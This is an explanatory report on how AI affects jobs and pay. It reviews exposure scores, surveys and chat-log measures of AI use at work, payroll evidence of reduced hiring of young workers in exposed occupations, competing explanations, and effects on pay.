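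Occupations with the same exposure can also have different prospects. BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall 5 percent by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow nearly 4 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) reports a similar split by education among the most exposed occupations. Employment is projected to grow 7.2 percent in those that require a bachelor's degree or more, but to shrink 4.2 percent in those that require some college and 3.6 percent in those that require a high-school education or less.

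These projections include BLS economists' own views about AI, so they are not independent evidence. Some of the expected decline has other causes. Telephone operators, for example, have been losing work to automated phone systems.

The labor economist Gad Levanon makes the harsher criticism that the scores were wrong about which jobs would decline. Two of the main rankings rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work, but in recent employment figures, clerical and sales jobs fell while many professional and managerial jobs grew. This is a strong objection to using the scores to predict which jobs will disappear, but a weaker one to using them to measure what AI can do, because people whose work AI speeds up may be in greater demand.

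### Why economists use the scores anyway

The scores still help predict where people will use AI. Murugan and colleagues compared national exposure scores with usage figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that more exposed countries used AI more in all three datasets. A country whose exposure score was 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. Richer countries have more office workers and better access to AI, so exposure may not cause all of this difference.

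Some evidence suggests that exposure scores can also help identify workers whose jobs are changing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The researchers used exposure scores to decide where to look, but an occupation's average score can't explain why younger workers were affected and more experienced ones weren't.

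BLS uses the scores in much the same way, to choose occupations for closer research. Its economists can't study hundreds of occupations in equal depth every year, so they used Felten, Raj and Seamans's scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to narrow the list. They consult studies and interview experts before deciding whether to change a projection. For someone choosing a career, the task ratings behind a score may be more useful than the score itself, because they show which parts of the job AI might take over.

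## Observed AI use and its early effects on jobs and pay

By May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. They used it most for analytic work such as research and data analysis, while many clerks near the top of the exposure rankings hardly used it. The clearest sign of an effect on employment is that employers now hire people in their early twenties less often in exposed occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

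### Who uses AI at work

The 45 percent figure comes from a national survey that Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed analyzed with Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher. Each round covers about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64, and the economists weight the answers to match official statistics. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they also asked about individual tasks. O*NET lists 2,040 detailed work activities, too many for one questionnaire, so each worker saw only the ten most important for their occupation. Workers marked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly used AI for.

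Among people who did each task, 61 percent used AI to read documents for technical information, 61 percent to prepare research reports and 58 percent to look for trends in data. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck, take specimens from patients or present a menu to customers.

AI use for interpersonal tasks falls in between. About 34 percent of people who direct an organization's operations used AI for that task, and 40 percent of those who resolve personnel or operational problems used it for that work.

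These figures are probably somewhat low, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software.

### Clerks who don't use it and executives who do

Exposure scores predict moderately well which occupations use AI. The score from Felten, Raj and Seamans explains 53 percent of the variation in AI use between occupations. Of the three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score, the one that assumes the most capable AI explains 50 percent, and the one that assumes the least capable explains under 5 percent.

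The table compares actual use with the use that the better version of Eloundou and colleagues' score would predict.

| Occupation | Use AI at work (percent) | Predicted from exposure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87 | 55 |
| Chief executives | 80 | 52 |
| Special education teachers | 71 | 39 |
| Customer service representatives | 30 | 61 |
| Data entry keyers | 27 | 56 |
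| Bank tellers | 18 | 52 |
| Medical secretaries | 17 | 61 |
| Receptionists | 8 | 54 |

The economists suggest that tellers and medical secretaries handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures, while executives and scientists have more freedom to experiment. They did not test this. Some gaps for individual occupations may be due to chance, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and a percentage based on 20 people can easily be off by 10 points. That might explain why construction equipment operators appear to use AI three times as much as predicted. The gap for clerical work is more credible because it recurs across clerical occupations.

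Low use of AI among clerks doesn't show that their jobs are unaffected, because the survey measures whether workers use AI, not whether their employers use it in their place. If a bank's chatbot answers a customer's question, customer service representatives have one fewer call to take, even though none of them has used AI.

### Same task, different habits

In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but use exceeds 70 percent in only about one in six. Use does not exceed 70 percent for any single task.

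People who do the same task differ a lot in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only 11 percent of this variation. Adding education, age, sex and race raises the share to 13 percent, so graduates use AI more than others mainly because they do different work. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 percent, because some people use AI for nearly everything they do and others for nothing.

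Part of the reason may be that people who learn to use AI on one task carry the habit over to others. The St. Louis Fed paper tests this by comparing workers whose other tasks are ones for which AI is popular with workers whose other tasks are not. When AI's popularity for a person's other tasks raised use on those tasks by 10 percentage points, use on the task in question was 5 to 7 points higher. The test assumes that AI enthusiasts don't seek out jobs full of tasks for which AI is popular. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation would make that assumption safer, but it leaves too little variation for a usable answer. If the finding is right, AI use will spread from analytic tasks into the rest of the job, even if the models don't improve.

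### What chat logs count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published figures on AI use based on chat logs, which software sorts by work task. The logs record what people typed, whereas a survey relies on memory. But across 332 types of task, the logs correlate only weakly with the survey (0.10 to 0.34) and with other companies' logs (0.08 to 0.38).

One difficulty is that a task's share of chats depends on three things:

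chats about a task = workers who do it × share of them who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers write code and 300 answer customers. If 60 percent of the coders use AI, and these 30 people have 20 chats a week each, they produce 600 chats. If 20 percent of the workers who answer customers use it, and these 60 people have 2 chats a week each, they produce 120. Coding then accounts for 83 percent of the chats, although twice as many people use AI to answer customers as to write code.

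Matching chats to O*NET tasks is also difficult. When an economics professor asks AI to analyze data, the matching O*NET task for professors is researching topics in their field. But the classifier usually has no information about who is asking, so it may label the chat as data analysis, which O*NET lists for other occupations. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. In most jobs, editing is part of another task, such as preparing a report.

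Chat logs are good evidence of the basic activities people use AI for, but poor evidence of their occupations. This matters because several studies of employment and pay use chat logs to decide which occupations are exposed to AI.

### Fewer beginners in exposed occupations

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16 percent relative fall in young workers' employment, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. An August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

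The new headline figure is a 19 percent shortfall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11 percent in those occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 81 percent (0.89/1.10) of what it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. The 16 percent figure is not directly comparable because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler method, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

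Older workers in the same occupations have done much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their employment has little effect on the total, which grew 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employers reduced the number of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI mostly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by firing them. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year 30 of them leave, get promoted or grow too old to count as young. If the firm hires 24 replacements instead of the usual 30, it will have 94 after a year without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed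 ones. But after 2022, hiring of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind hiring in the least exposed ones.

They also used Anthropic's logs to separate conversations in which Claude does a task for the user (automation) from those in which it helps the user do it (assistance). The table shows, for each measure, how many percentage points faster or slower employment grew in an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher, with the other measure and total Claude use held constant.

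| Age | More automation | More assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The automation figures for the two youngest groups are clearly different from zero, and so is the assistance figure for people in their forties. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates, for example, would hurt young people mainly in occupations where Claude takes over the task. This evidence relies on the same kind of chat classification that the St. Louis Fed paper criticizes. Random classification errors would normally weaken such a pattern rather than create it, but the errors may not be random. The result for the youngest workers held up when the economists repeated the analysis with Anthropic's later data.

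### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so something else could have held back hiring in them. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for several other possible causes. The estimates are based on firms with records back to 2018.

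| Allowing for | Relative change in employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 |

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone can't separate their effects. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and allowing for this sensitivity hardly changes the estimate. The measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020, though, and may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

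Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and their later cutbacks appear to explain little of the gap. It shrinks only slightly when the economists leave those companies out, and it barely changes when they leave out computer occupations.

A broader version of the over-hiring argument is stronger, but it can't easily explain the whole fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then started to fall well before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline. By November 2022 the gap was back to its pre-pandemic level, where a simple correction should have ended, but exposed occupations then lost about another 17 points.

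Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. It can't be the whole explanation, because the payroll data show slower growth even in exposed jobs that people can't do from home. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found a much weaker link between AI and junior hiring once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a similar method on the payroll records and still found the link, which suggests that the disagreement comes mostly from differences in the data.

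Of the three controls, the share of graduates in an occupation makes the biggest difference. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and adjusting for all three leaves a result too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Perhaps demand for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer learning during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach; if so, the adjustment removes part of its real effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. But even among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so problems specific to graduates can't explain the whole pattern.

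The payroll figures also may not represent the whole country, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They disagree sharply for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. The evidence for a large shortfall is therefore stronger in white-collar business services than across the economy.

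### Employers that adopted AI and employers that didn't

If AI is reducing demand for beginners, employers that use it should be hiring fewer of them than employers that don't. The payroll study can't test this because ADP's records don't identify the firms, but Danish records make the test possible. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, teaching, accounting and office clerical work.

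Workers used chatbots much more where employers supported their use. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work, and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. At these workplaces, 19 percent of workers said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

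But earnings and hours hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. They found no effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day.

As in the United States, employment of young people had fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, since any direct effect of adopting it should have appeared first at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

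The comparison has three weaknesses. First, four in ten workers had tried chatbots even at workplaces without a policy on them, so those workplaces were not free of AI. Second, an employer may stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. Either would reduce hiring at workplaces that had not adopted AI, so comparing them with adopters would hide the effect. Third, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably do software tasks that take a skilled person hours. The results rule out a large effect of early chatbots on the people and workplaces that used them, but they do not rule out an effect of the systems employers can buy now.

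State-level comparisons in the payroll data suggest the opposite. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19 percent in the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their labor force, and fell least where use was lowest. States with heavy AI use differ from the rest in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the Danish comparison of workplaces, but it covers a more recent period.

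Among Danish chatbot users, about 17 percent of those at workplaces with active policies had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some moved to occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to affect average earnings, and ambitious people may simply be more likely both to try AI and to change jobs.

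### Workers with and without degrees

So far, national figures don't show employment falling among graduates in AI-exposed occupations, as would be expected if AI were destroying abstract work, which is most common among graduates. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, used the government's monthly household survey to compare average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. The table gives the change in employment associated with a one-point rise in an occupation's AI exposure, on a scale where Pew's examples run from 0 to 3.5. The breakdown by schooling comes from Adkins (2026), *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*.

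| Schooling | Men (percent) | Women (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8 | −9.5 |
| Some college | +3.6 | −6.0 |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| All | +6.3 | +0.2 |

Exposure had almost no relation to job growth among graduates of either sex. The losses were among women without degrees. Many of these women work as clerks, and computers had been taking over clerical jobs for decades, so the losses look more like the old decline of routine office work than a new decline of abstract work. This is an inference, because the figures don't separate clerks from other exposed workers, and it doesn't explain why men without degrees did so well.

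Pew's comparison can't isolate the effect of AI because it spans the pandemic and its result includes any change between 2019 and 2022. It also combines all ages, so growth among older graduates could hide a shortfall among young ones.

The payroll data give another reason not to attribute the gap between women and men to AI. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly for women than for men by about the same amount in occupations with little AI exposure as in those with a lot (Fortune, 2026). If AI were causing that gap, it should be wider where exposure is higher. The payroll comparison covers entry-level workers and Pew's covers everyone, so both findings could be correct.

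### Pay

Studies disagree more about pay than about employment. In the American payroll data, base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. Averages could be misleading, because a firm that hires fewer beginners is left with more experienced, better-paid staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relation to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed jobs.

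By contrast, Azar and colleagues linked higher exposure to lower wages but not to lower employment. The Danish study is consistent with this because it compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations, so a fall in pay that affected everyone in an occupation would cancel out.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, also report lower pay without lower employment. They estimate that real wage growth fell 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations with heavy Claude use, mostly among low earners, with no significant effect on the best paid. This is weak evidence about who has lost pay, because the St. Louis Fed economists name the paper among those whose method of assigning chats to occupations they consider inaccurate. If the estimate were right, AI would be hurting the people who do the least abstract work.

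### Abstract work or beginners' work?

The payroll studies show that age matters a great deal within the same occupation, and a simple account of AI replacing abstract work doesn't explain this. Older software developers do at least as much abstract work as younger ones, yet employment in exposed occupations has held up well for older workers. The shortfall also isn't limited to highly abstract jobs, since young people have lost ground in customer service as well as in software development. None of these studies ranks occupations by an abstract score, so they can't show how much the loss depends on abstract content.

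Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for recording a lease, while an experienced one also knows which clients tend to leave things out. Abstract work uses both kinds of knowledge, but a beginner has mostly the codified kind.

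To test this, the economists measured each occupation's codified knowledge by the schooling it requires and by subjects such as mathematics and law, and its tacit knowledge by the experience it requires and by activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers holds after controlling for the share of graduates. Because required schooling is part of the codified measure, the test doesn't clearly show whether young people suffer from the kind of knowledge they have or from a weak market for graduates in general.

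Experience also seems to protect workers later in some occupations than in others. In occupations with few graduates, employment trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI diverge for workers up to age 30, not only for those under 26. A few years in a call center may teach workers fewer skills that AI lacks than a few years in a law firm would.

The best explanation is that AI takes over the parts of white-collar jobs that follow known methods and produce work someone can check, such as a first draft, a standard piece of code or an answer to a common question. Some of these tasks are abstract by any usual measure. Employers give many of them to beginners, while senior staff decide what to ask for and whether the result is good enough. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing occupations, not from observing which tasks employers stopped giving to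 new recruits.

A shortage of first jobs could affect graduates well beyond their early twenties. Graduates' pay advantage grows over their careers, so someone who can't get a first professional job misses that growth as well as the starting salary. Employers may also regret saving money by hiring fewer beginners. A law firm that stops hiring junior lawyers can rely on its senior ones for years, but if its competitors do the same, there will eventually be few experienced lawyers to hire.
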